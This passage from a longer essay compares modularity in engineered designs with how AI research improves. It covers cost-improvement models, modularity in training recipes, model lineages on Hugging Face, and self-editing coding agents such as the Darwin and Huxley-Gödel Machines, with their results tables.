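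The researchers' explanation is that a design reflects its makers and their incentives. Volunteers scattered around the world need parts they can work on alone, while colleagues in one office can settle a conflict between two parts by talking, so they have less reason to keep the parts separate. The same researchers call this the "mirroring" hypothesis in *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*. Comparing Linux and Mozilla can't establish the hypothesis, because the two programs differed in more than their teams. But Mozilla's redesign shows that deliberate work can make a tangled program modular.

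Linux can be modular compared with Mozilla and still overlap heavily compared with *E. coli*, because the two studies used different measures. Yan and colleagues counted any shared component as an overlap. How far a change spreads matters more to a programmer, and a widely used function with a stable purpose may rarely force changes elsewhere.

### Fixed interfaces and parallel trials

In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, the economists Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark explain how designers can share parts and still change them freely. They divide a modular design into visible and hidden parts. The visible part contains the design rules, which everyone must follow for the modules to work together. Decisions inside a hidden module do not affect any other module. For a disk drive, the rules might fix the connector, the voltage and the commands it must accept. The drive's maker can change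 everything else without asking anyone.

Each module then gives its designers an option in the financial sense, a right without an obligation. They can build a new version and keep the old one if the new one isn't better. In another invented example, four teams each build all ten parts of a product, and every part has an even chance of turning out well. If parts from different teams don't fit together, the buyer has to choose one whole product, and the best of the four has 6.6 good parts on average. If all the teams followed the same design rules, the buyer can combine the best version of each part and get 9.4 good parts on average. Both cases involve forty trials, so the gain comes entirely from getting more out of each trial. Recombination helped MacKay's sexual populations for the same reason.

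Modules also increase the number of trials, because teams that share only an interface can work at the same time without consulting each other. Baldwin and Clark set out the theory in *Design Rules*, and in a passage quoted by Mark Nottingham they argue that many independent actors pursuing such options speed up change in the whole system. According to the book's catalogue record, they attribute much of the computer industry's growth to this. It is hard to say how much modularity contributed, though, because transistors were also getting cheaper very quickly in the same decades.

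The design rules are the hardest part to change because every module depends on them. They are a hub, much like a generic function in Linux, and a mistake in them affects everyone. Good boundaries between modules are also hard to find in advance. *Modularity and Innovation* (2004) gives the example of Intel's Itanium chip. As many as 500 engineers, chip architects and programmers worked on it. They repeatedly underestimated the difficulty and found a suitable division into modules largely by trial and error.

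### A model of dependent parts

How much do dependencies slow improvement? McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, answer with a model simple enough to solve. A technology has *n* components, and its total cost is the sum of theirs. A component can be a physical part or a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room, which a factory might do with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. A change to any component affects the costs of *d* components, itself included. Each attempt at innovation has four steps:

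1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the components whose costs depend on it.
3. Draw new random costs for the whole cluster.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise restore the old ones.

Take first a component that affects only itself, so *d* is 1, and let new costs fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. If the present cost is *c*, the chance that a new draw is cheaper is also *c*. A successful draw lands halfway between 0 and *c* on average, so it saves *c*/2. The average saving per attempt is therefore

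*c* × *c*/2 = *c*²/2.

When the cost has halved, successes are half as frequent and each saves half as much. The next halving therefore takes twice as many attempts as the last, so the cost falls in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of attempts. This shortcut gives the right shape for the curve but not its exact level, which is 1/(1 + *t*) on average.

When *d* is 3, an attempt succeeds only if the three new costs add up to less than the old total *C*. The possible combinations of three costs fill a cube with sides of length 1, and those that total less than *C* fill one corner of it. When *C* is below 1, the volume of that corner, and so the chance of success, is *C*³/6. Halving the cost makes the next success eight times rarer, so each halving takes eight times as many attempts as the one before. The cost therefore falls only as the cube root of 1/*t*.

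Components also differ in how hard they are to improve. The model captures this with a number *γ* (gamma): the chance of finding a cost below *c* is proportional to *c*^*γ*, so a larger *γ* makes further improvements rarer as the cost falls. After many attempts the general result is

cost ∝ *t*^(−1/(*γd*)).

The table applies it with *γ* equal to 1, a starting cost of 1 and all constants left out.

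| Components redrawn together (*d*) | Cost after 1,000 attempts | Fall in cost when attempts double | Attempts needed to reach 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 29% | 1 million |
| 3 | 0.1 | 21% | 1 billion |
| 10 | 0.5 | 7% | 10^30 |

After 1,000 attempts, the design with independent components costs a thousandth of what it did at the start, and the design with clusters of three costs a tenth. The clustered design would need a billion attempts to reach a thousandth of its starting cost.

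Leaving out the constants exaggerates the early gap. Suppose a product has three components, each with a starting cost of 1. If they are independent, 1,000 attempts divided among them reduce the total cost from 3 to about 0.009. If every change affects all three, the total falls to about 0.16. The dependent design then costs 18 times as much, not the 100 times estimated without the constants, although the gap keeps widening with further attempts.

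The exponent does not depend on the number of components, so by this account size does not slow a complex product's improvement in the long run. A design with more components takes longer to settle into the curve, but after that a machine with ten thousand loosely connected parts improves by the same percentage per doubling as one with ten.

### Bottlenecks

In real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. A component can become cheaper when an attempt starts from it or from another component that affects it. Its long-run pace of improvement depends on the smallest cluster that contains it, because attempts on small clusters succeed most often. The whole technology eventually improves at the pace of its slowest component, because the others become so cheap that they add little to the total cost.

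McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven components to see how this affects the cost curve. In one design, four components tied as the slowest to improve, each with a smallest cluster of two. Their lucky and unlucky periods averaged out, so the total cost fell steadily. In another, one component could improve only in clusters of four or more. Its cost came to dominate the total, which stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply whenever an attempt to improve that component succeeded. Two runs of the same design could look quite different, depending on when those successes came.

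Removing dependencies therefore speeds up long-run improvement only if it relieves the bottleneck. Separating two components that already improve quickly does not change the long-run rate. A designer has to find the bottleneck first, and can use a design structure matrix to look for it.

### How well the model fits

Wright's 20% fall per doubling corresponds to a *γd* of about 3. McNerney and colleagues also plot cost histories for coal plants, ethanol, solar cells and transistors, and draw a power law through each. These curves support the power-law form of the result but not its explanation, because nobody had measured *d* for the four technologies. A *γd* of 3 could mean clusters of three components that are fairly easy to improve, or independent components that are hard to improve.

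McNerney and colleagues propose a proper test, in which researchers would draw up design structure matrices for many technologies, calculate the complexity of each, and check whether the more complex ones had improved more slowly. They name several obstacles. Nobody knows how to measure *γ* separately. A matrix of a car's main systems gives a different complexity from a matrix of its individual parts. And nobody counts attempts at innovation, so researchers have to use a proxy such as cumulative production or research spending.

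Other factors also affect how fast a technology improves. Candles and hammocks have few parts that could interfere with one another, yet Singh and colleagues estimate that they improve far more slowly than software, even though programs such as Linux contain many shared functions. Perhaps candle makers try few new ideas or have few left to find, while programmers can test a change in minutes. Dependencies may explain why one program improves faster than another, but these figures give little reason to think they explain why software improves faster than candles.

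The model also leaves out where new ideas come from. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticizes this model and its predecessors for omitting the exchange between science and technology. A discovery in physics can open up options whose costs were not in the original range. The paper also describes a simulation by Arthur and Polak in which logic circuits evolve towards set goals. Complex circuits appeared only after circuits of intermediate complexity, as in Simon's account of watchmaking. The simulation represents the product in more detail but does not track performance over time.

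### Foresight and redesign

Of the things the model leaves out, foresight matters most for comparing design with evolution. Each new cost is drawn without regard to the present design or anything learned from earlier attempts. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better, and they suggest drawing new costs relative to the current ones.

That change could matter a great deal. Suppose each new cost falls anywhere between zero and twice the present cost. Half of all attempts then succeed, however cheap the component has become, and the average cost falls exponentially, by 25% per attempt, with no slowdown. With three dependent components of equal cost, half of the attempts still succeed, but the first attempt saves only about 14% on average. Dependencies still slow progress in this version, but they no longer make each halving of the cost harder than the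 last. Real designers probably fall between the two versions, since knowledge of the current design helps them but good ideas become harder to find.

The model also keeps the dependencies fixed, whereas Mozilla's engineers changed theirs. In the table, a design with clusters of three reaches a cost of 0.1 after 1,000 attempts and would need another 999,000 to reach 0.01. If engineers first made the components independent, without changing their costs, the same reduction would take about 90 attempts. Even if the redesign took as much work as several hundred thousand attempts, the total work would be less.

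Like Hora's extra joining steps, such a redesign takes work now and saves work only later, so someone has to expect the savings and be willing to do the work first. This is true whether people or AI agents write the code, and a team judged only on this month's results has little reason to start.

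## Human-run AI research as an improving system

AI laboratories can redesign some parts of their systems in an afternoon, but there are others they can barely change on purpose. People did nearly all of this work until AI agents began to speed it up in 2026, so the human record is the baseline for judging research by AI.

Most variation in human-run research is directed. For example, a researcher suspects that a stricter filter for web text will help, changes only that part of the training recipe, and trains a small model with and without the change. This comparison is called an ablation. The first test is usually validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that was not in its training data. Changes that lower it go on to larger runs, then to benchmarks and finally to users. Later models inherit the successful changes through code, datasets, papers and sometimes weights.

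### Parts that researchers can swap

Much of a training recipe is modular. The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into adjustments of the weights, works in much the same way for many kinds of network. A data pipeline delivers text in a standard form. A harness exchanges text with a model, so developers can often put a newer model in an old harness.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested how much the benefit of better data depends on the model recipe, which includes such things as architecture and optimiser. They chose one public text collection and one published recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on all 49 combinations. The sum of a fixed contribution from each text collection and a fixed contribution from each recipe accounted for 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Better data therefore helped almost regardless of the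 recipe, as expected in a modular design.

Over the whole period, newer data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered less. Much of that work kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that does not show up in small runs. Small models may also gain more from clean data, because they have less capacity to spare for bad text.

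However, the parts are not fully independent. If the two gains multiplied, changing both would give a 44-fold saving. Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a similar shortfall among changes to the model and its training. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold saving. Some improvements may fix the same weakness, leaving less for the second to fix.

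### Weights and their side effects

A model's weights have no such boundaries. Training adjusts all of them together, and no engineer assigns particular weights to particular skills. As Erden and Faltings explain, training on a new task rewards only performance on that task, so it can overwrite weights that older skills depend on. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. The same network can learn both tasks if it trains on them together, so the forgetting isn't caused by a lack of capacity.

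*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows this kind of disorder in networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Researchers can also display every internal unit's activity as an image to see how the network builds up the picture.

One of these networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking their favourites from 15 variants at a time, with no set target. Kumar and colleagues took a second network with the same layout but random weights and trained it until its skull looked the same. They used gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly nudges all the weights in the direction that reduces error.

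The networks are very different internally. The bred network establishes left-right symmetry in its early layers and uses it throughout. Changing one of its weights can open the skull's mouth, and changing another makes it wink. The trained network computes the two sides separately until its last layer, and changing any of its weights produces a meaningless distortion.

Kumar and colleagues call the second arrangement a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network encodes one regularity several times, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. They compare it to spaghetti code full of copied passages. Entanglement is a form of pleiotropy in which a single weight, rather than a single gene, affects several features.

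The goal probably mattered more than the method in making the skull's evolved network better organised than an engineered one. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks were more bloated than the originals. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical long before any of them resembled a skull, and later pictures built on that symmetry. Changing goals may have helped, as they did for Kashtan and Alon's circuits.

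These small networks show that models can have identical behaviour but very different structures, so a high score does not guarantee that a model will be easy to improve. We cannot infer from them how entangled large language models are, because each network learned only one picture. A model that learns from far more examples might have to find general rules.

The evidence from large models is indirect. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but failed all three with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have learned a general method of adding, or only seen enough examples to cover both cases.

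Two follow-ups narrow the question a little. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions, but only in networks whose depth and connectivity fall within a narrow range. The paper leaves out transformers, the architecture behind current language models, because it is unclear what a well-organised solution would look like in them.

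In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether better organisation reduces side effects. In one task, they repeatedly retrained networks on the right half of the V-shaped graph of *y* = |*x*|, first towards a different slope and then back, and checked what happened to the left half. Networks built by hand to treat both halves alike forgot substantially less than conventionally trained ones, and so did Picbreeder networks in a similar test with images. The advantage held only when the new material suited the network's organisation and did not differ too much from the old.

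Neural networks may not need breeding to become better organised internally. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a network alongside a second one that rewards it for internal patterns regular enough to compress. With the best settings, a small transformer learned to solve unfamiliar division problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, in about a twelfth of the usual training steps. The effect on large language models is still unknown.

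### Four ways for a model to inherit

Since developers cannot easily edit weights by hand, they pass on improvements in other ways.

| Route | What the new model receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from an improved recipe | Data, code and design, but no learned weights | A full training run |
| Fine-tuning | The parent's weights, which further training adjusts | Possible damage to older skills |
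| Merging | A combination of several models' weights | Usually works only for close relatives |
| Distillation | The parent's outputs, as training examples | Omits whatever the outputs do not reveal |

Retraining most resembles biological inheritance, because the new model gets the instructions but has to learn everything again. This takes a lot of compute, but it removes any damage that earlier rounds of fine-tuning left in the weights. Fine-tuning keeps what the parent model learned, along with any entanglement.

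In distillation, a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's answers, so it needs neither the teacher's weights nor the same architecture. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a compact version of the language model BERT. It retained 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took about 3% as much computing, not counting the computing used to train BERT. Distillation greatly reduces the computing needed to reproduce existing abilities, but someone still has to train a more capable model first.

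### Family trees on Hugging Face

Open models leave a public record of their ancestry. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. One family descends from IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. Only two of the original model's 18 children had children of their own. Other lineages run to nearly 40 generations. Merging models, which resembles sexual reproduction, is much rarer than deriving a model from a single parent.

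These descendants also account for much of what people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of Hugging Face downloads to fine-tuned models and another 16% to models made by continuing the parent's original training.

Laufer and colleagues used each model's metadata, such as its licence, languages and type of task, as a stand-in for DNA. Related models had more in common than random pairs, as expected. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were usually more similar to each other than to the parent.

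Under random mutation, siblings would resemble their parent more than they resemble each other. Suppose a parent has ten traits and each child changes three at random. Each child shares seven traits with the parent, but two siblings share only about five. If every child instead makes the same three changes, siblings share all ten. The changes on Hugging Face were closer to this second case, which suggests that developers were responding to similar demands.

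The individual traits also changed in consistent directions. Licences differed between parent and child in 15% of cases, and 84% of the changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive or commercial licences to more permissive ones. Some of these changes may have violated the parent's licence. Descendants listed fewer languages, increasingly just English, and their documentation was about half as long.

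Laufer and colleagues show directed variation on a large scale, but they don't show whether the descendants were better. They compared descriptions of models, not weights or performance, and a developer can drop a language from the description without removing it from the model. Some of the resemblance between siblings may also come from shared software, since about 30% of descendants had documentation labeled as automatically generated.

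### How fast the recipe improves

To measure improvement in the recipe separately from growth in computing, researchers compare how much computing two recipes need for the same result:

efficiency gain = computing the old recipe needs / computing the new recipe needs

If a model that once took 100 units of computing now takes 20, efficiency has improved fivefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also measures progress as the increase in capability from a fixed amount of computing. Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely.

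| Source | Basis | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model of released AI systems | 6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to the budgets of 2023 | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments on data and recipes | 1.6× |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including training after the initial stage | 10×, plausibly 2× to 50× |

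The rows cover different periods and stages of training, so they conflict less than they seem to. Scale also explains part of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers needed about an eighth as much computing as LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one step at a time, to reach a modest level of performance, and only 1/29 as much to reach a more demanding level.

Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to 2023 budgets and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. Moving from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed another 3.7. These two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The other changes they considered together contributed only a factor of 2.6.

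A laboratory could therefore record rapid "algorithmic progress" for years after its last important idea, just by training larger models. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that uses only part of its network for each piece of text. As budgets grow, its advantage over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays twofold.

The experimental models had at most 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long, and a small error in a trend becomes large at budgets thousands of times greater. Epoch AI adds that capabilities recently rose in a year when training budgets grew little, which better data would explain more easily than scale. Data and scale probably both matter, but nobody has measured how much each contributes in the largest models.

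Budgets have mostly grown fast. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing used to train the most demanding models has increased about fivefold a year. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective computing grows tenfold a year from better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms combined. Epoch AI's best guess is that software alone contributes tenfold a year.

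If much of the measured progress depends on growing budgets, it could slow when budgets stop growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough computing power to exploit them. But it also points out that researchers with a fixed budget might instead look for improvements that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. Past innovations favoured large scale partly because laboratories expected to have it.

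### What limits human researchers

With the same amount of computing, a laboratory can train one full-size model or a hundred models that each use a hundredth as much. The small runs let it test more ideas, but the results are less reliable. A change like the transformer may look modest in a small test, and a change that hurts small models might help large ones. Small runs can also make a change look better than it is. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Laboratories therefore have to confirm promising ideas in large runs, which use so much computing that they can do only a few.

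In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) combines several estimates and finds that AI efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. From these figures he calculates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

The computing needed for a given result would then fall by slightly more than half with each doubling of effort, compared with the 20% fall in labour per doubling for Wright's aircraft. The two curves measure experience differently, but such a return would be high for any technology. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of about a 1.4-fold to 5.7-fold reduction in computing per doubling. Epoch AI warns that such estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs.

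Tadepalli expects ideas to become harder to find, because laboratories can make each discovery only once. They have already removed duplicated text from their training data, for example, and corrected the balance between data and model size. Doubling the number of researchers also less than doubles the rate of progress if they duplicate one another's work.

Secrecy makes duplication more likely. Companies can sell access to a model while hiding its weights, code and training data, so two laboratories may each find half of a good combination and never combine them. Lenski's bacteria face the same problem when helpful mutations arise in separate lineages. Publications and researchers who change jobs spread some ideas between laboratories. Distillation can also transfer abilities, because the student model needs only the teacher model's outputs. Epoch AI suggests that distillation may have helped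 the Chinese company DeepSeek come close to OpenAI's o1 model within months, with less computing power.

Secrecy also makes progress harder to measure. Outsiders often don't know how much computing power went into training a model, and some estimates assume that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. According to Epoch AI, correcting that assumption could lower one estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

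Finally, benchmarks become less useful as models improve. On a test of 500 questions, a model that halves its predecessor's error rate from 50% to 25% gets 125 more answers right, far more than chance could explain. A model that halves it from 2% to 1% gets only five more right, which could easily be luck, so the test no longer reliably shows which model is better. Developers can also tune a model to a familiar benchmark without improving its performance elsewhere.

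Harder tests restore the signal for a while. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of task that an AI model has an even chance of completing, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli reports that this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023 for the leading models. The scale has no upper limit, but extending it takes more human work each time, because someone has to design longer tasks and time skilled people completing them.

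## Coding agents that rewrite themselves, and why the best scorer may be a poor parent

In human-run AI research, people propose most of the changes and decide which ones to keep. A coding agent, which is a language model with tools for reading, writing and running code, can do much of this work on its own harness, because the harness is also code. Since 2024, several research groups have built agents that edit their own harnesses and pass the edits on to descendants. The experimenters have records of every agent's parent, its test scores and the cost of the search, whereas outsiders have no such records for the leading laboratories' research.

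### From proof to trial

Programs that rewrite themselves are older than language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could modify and test its own problem-solving rules. Its user still had to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a design that would not need this help. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that works on a task while also searching for proofs about itself. Its axioms describe its code, hardware, environment and utility function, which puts a value on future success. The machine switches to a new version of itself once it finds a proof that switching now has a higher expected utility than carrying on unchanged. The new version can replace any part of the code, including the proof search. Because carrying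 on includes the chance of finding a better version later, the proof shows that switching beats waiting. But the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also run out of time and memory.

A coding agent cannot prove in advance that a change to itself will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a seemingly useful tool for running tests. The tool's effect depends on the model's training and the task, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse an agent in another. The system described in the paper therefore makes the change first and then measures the result.

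### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with just one. This first agent runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, and its only tools are a command line and an editor that can only display or overwrite whole files. The main benchmark is SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a problem if its changes to the project's code pass tests it has not seen.

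Each iteration begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of becoming the parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where *α* is the share of tasks it solved and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. High scores raise this weight, and each working child lowers it. An agent that solved 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solved only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent. Because the weight never falls to zero, even a poor scorer may eventually have descendants.

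A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the record of a task the parent failed, along with the parent's attempted solution and the official tests. It proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a programmer. The parent carries out this request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 to diagnose failures because it reasoned better than the other models available to them, but they see no fundamental reason why the agent couldn't do this itself.

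Every child then attempts 10 tasks, and those that show they can still edit code attempt another 50. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best agents in the archive attempts 140 more. Testing in stages saves money, since 60 tasks cost about $350. Any child that still works and can edit code joins the archive, however low its score.

### What eighty iterations achieved

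After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The edits were mostly the kind a programmer might make. For example, the best SWE-bench agent could view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage instead of the whole file. It also tried again if it had changed nothing or only the tests.

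The Polyglot result also shows why researchers should retest the winner of a search on new tasks. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 or so exercises used during the search, but only 30.7% on the full collection. When an agent is chosen as the best of many, its score on the tasks used to choose it is usually partly due to luck.

These scores are now out of date. A later experiment in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) began with an agent that had only a command line and ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025. The agent solved 53.2% of SWE-bench's 500 checked tasks before making any edits to itself, and the leading agents of late 2026 solve most of the benchmark. The comparisons between versions of the search are more informative than the scores.

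Zhang and colleagues removed one feature at a time to see what it contributed. In one version, the starting agent made every edit, so any improvement in later agents' coding could not improve the edits. Another version had no archive, and each new agent descended from the most recent one that worked. They also tested a greedy version that always used the best scorer as the parent.

| Version of the search | Best SWE-bench score | Best Polyglot score (tasks used in the search) |
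|---|---|---|
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive there was almost no progress, because one bad edit made every later improvement harder. Self-editing added 11 percentage points on SWE-bench. It also seems to have made the agents better at producing new agents that worked. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. At least part of the gain therefore came from a higher chance that a trial helps, which is one of the four factors.

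The full system's advantage is less clear per dollar. Its run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the runs without self-editing or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. The full system gained 30 points, or 1.4 per thousand dollars, and the version without self-editing gained 19 points, or 1.9 per thousand dollars. However, that version's progress had tapered off early, so another $12,000 might have added little. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Chance may therefore explain some of the differences between versions.

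At iterations 4 and 56 of the SWE-bench run, the winning lineage produced an agent that scored lower than its parent, but later descendants outperformed all their predecessors. A greedy search would have abandoned the lineage at the first dip. Among Woods and colleagues' bacteria, the strain that eventually took over had also once been the less fit one.

### What stayed fixed

Only the harness evolved, while the models' weights stayed fixed. The agents also could not change the search procedure, which consisted of the archive, the choice of parents and the tests. Zhang and colleagues kept it fixed because searching for better procedures as well might take exponentially more computing. Changing the weights would have taken longer, but according to Ren and colleagues, weight changes consolidate gains more stably.

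These edits, made with one model, can also greatly help its successor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks with the harness evolved on that benchmark, compared with 19.0% with the original. But the harness evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score there only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements generalise. The Polyglot result fits at least as well with the explanation that the edits mostly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the stronger model did not share.

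People had reached a similar level by hand. OpenHands, the best open-source harness whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, solved 51.0% of the same SWE-bench tasks with the same model. The experiment shows that an automated search could match good human engineering of a harness. It does not show that agents could improve the model itself, and testing that would have required a training run for every trial.

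### Choosing parents by their descendants

Choosing parents by score assumes that agents that code well also produce good descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies only partly on this assumption, because it also favours agents with few children. An earlier system, SICA, relies on it completely, because its best scorer always becomes the next editor (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026).

Researchers have since built several variants, including *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026). The Huxley-Gödel Machine of Wang and colleagues is the most relevant to evolvability, because it tries to measure an agent's evolvability directly. They took the name from the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, so mammals form one clade and primates form a smaller one inside it. An agent's clade metaproductivity is

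CMP(*a*) = expected score of the best agent in *a*'s clade when the search ends.

The expectation covers everything that could happen before the search ends, so it depends on the remaining budget and on how the search picks parents, as well as on the agent. A change can raise metaproductivity without raising the agent's own score. Wang and colleagues found an edit in their runs that made an agent carry out several rounds of self-editing whenever it was told to do one.

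Wang and colleagues prove that a search that knew every agent's true metaproductivity could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, and that each self-edit uses one unit of the budget while the Gödel machine's proofs use none. A real search has to estimate metaproductivity, so its results depend on how accurate those estimates are.

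The estimate is simple:

estimated CMP(*a*) = tasks solved by *a*'s clade / tasks attempted by *a*'s clade.

In an invented example, agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks, and its children solve 9 of 30. Its clade, meaning A and its children together, has solved 39 of 90 tasks, or 43%. Agent B solves 24 of 60, but its children solve 33 of 60, so its clade has solved 57 of 120, or 47.5%. A greedy search would choose A as a parent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to choose B.

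A clade's average score is a better guide to its best member than it seems, because the system tests high scorers more often. Their results therefore count for more in the average and pull it towards the best members' scores. Pooling the results also reduces the effect of luck, because a clade has more test results than any one agent in it.

The system chooses the next parent partly at random. It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred close to that agent's estimate, and the agent with the highest number becomes the next parent. The distribution is wide for a clade with few test results, so such a clade still has a chance. As the budget runs out, the distributions narrow and the system settles on agents whose clades have the best records.

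The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates testing agents from creating new ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a whole batch of tasks, even if it fails the first several. The Huxley-Gödel Machine assigns one task at a time, so it can go back to testing an older agent that looks more promising. It creates a new agent only when the number of agents is no larger than the number of tests so far raised to the power of 0.6. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800, so the average number of tests per agent rises as the search continues.

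### Does the estimate predict success?

After each search had finished, Wang and colleagues tested how well the measure each system uses to choose agents predicted the scores of their descendants. That measure is the agent's own score in SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the clade estimate in the Huxley-Gödel Machine. For every agent with descendants, they correlated the measure with the best score among those descendants. In the weighted correlations, predictions based on more test results count more.

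| System | Weighted, 60 SWE-bench tasks | Unweighted, 60 SWE-bench tasks | Weighted, Polyglot | Unweighted, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line prediction explains. By this measure, an agent's own score explained 8% of the variation in its descendants' success in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 20% in SICA, while the clade estimate explained 61%. A good score is therefore only weak evidence that an agent will have good descendants.

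This comparison could easily have been circular, because a clade's record includes the descendants whose success it should predict. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues calculated the clade estimate without the agent itself or the whole branch that contained its best descendant. If an agent had three children, for example, and its best descendant was a grandchild through the eldest, only the two younger children and their descendants counted. The researchers also left the agent's own score out of the target, since otherwise the score could have partly predicted itself.

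Each system produced its own family tree, so the correlations come from different sets of agents and may not be directly comparable. Without the weighting, the clade estimate's lead over SICA on SWE-bench is also smaller, at 0.512 against 0.444. For a new agent with no children, the clade estimate consists only of the agent's own results, so the search has to run trials on offspring before the estimate can distinguish a good parent from a good scorer.

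### Scores and computing hours

To compare the searches themselves, Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same starting agent and a limit of 800 task attempts.

| System | 60 SWE-bench tasks | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
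| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

SICA ran into repeated errors on SWE-bench after 360 attempts because its inputs had become too long for the model. The Huxley-Gödel Machine led on both benchmarks, but on 60 tasks the difference between 56.7% and 53.3% is only two tasks, which is too few to rule out luck.

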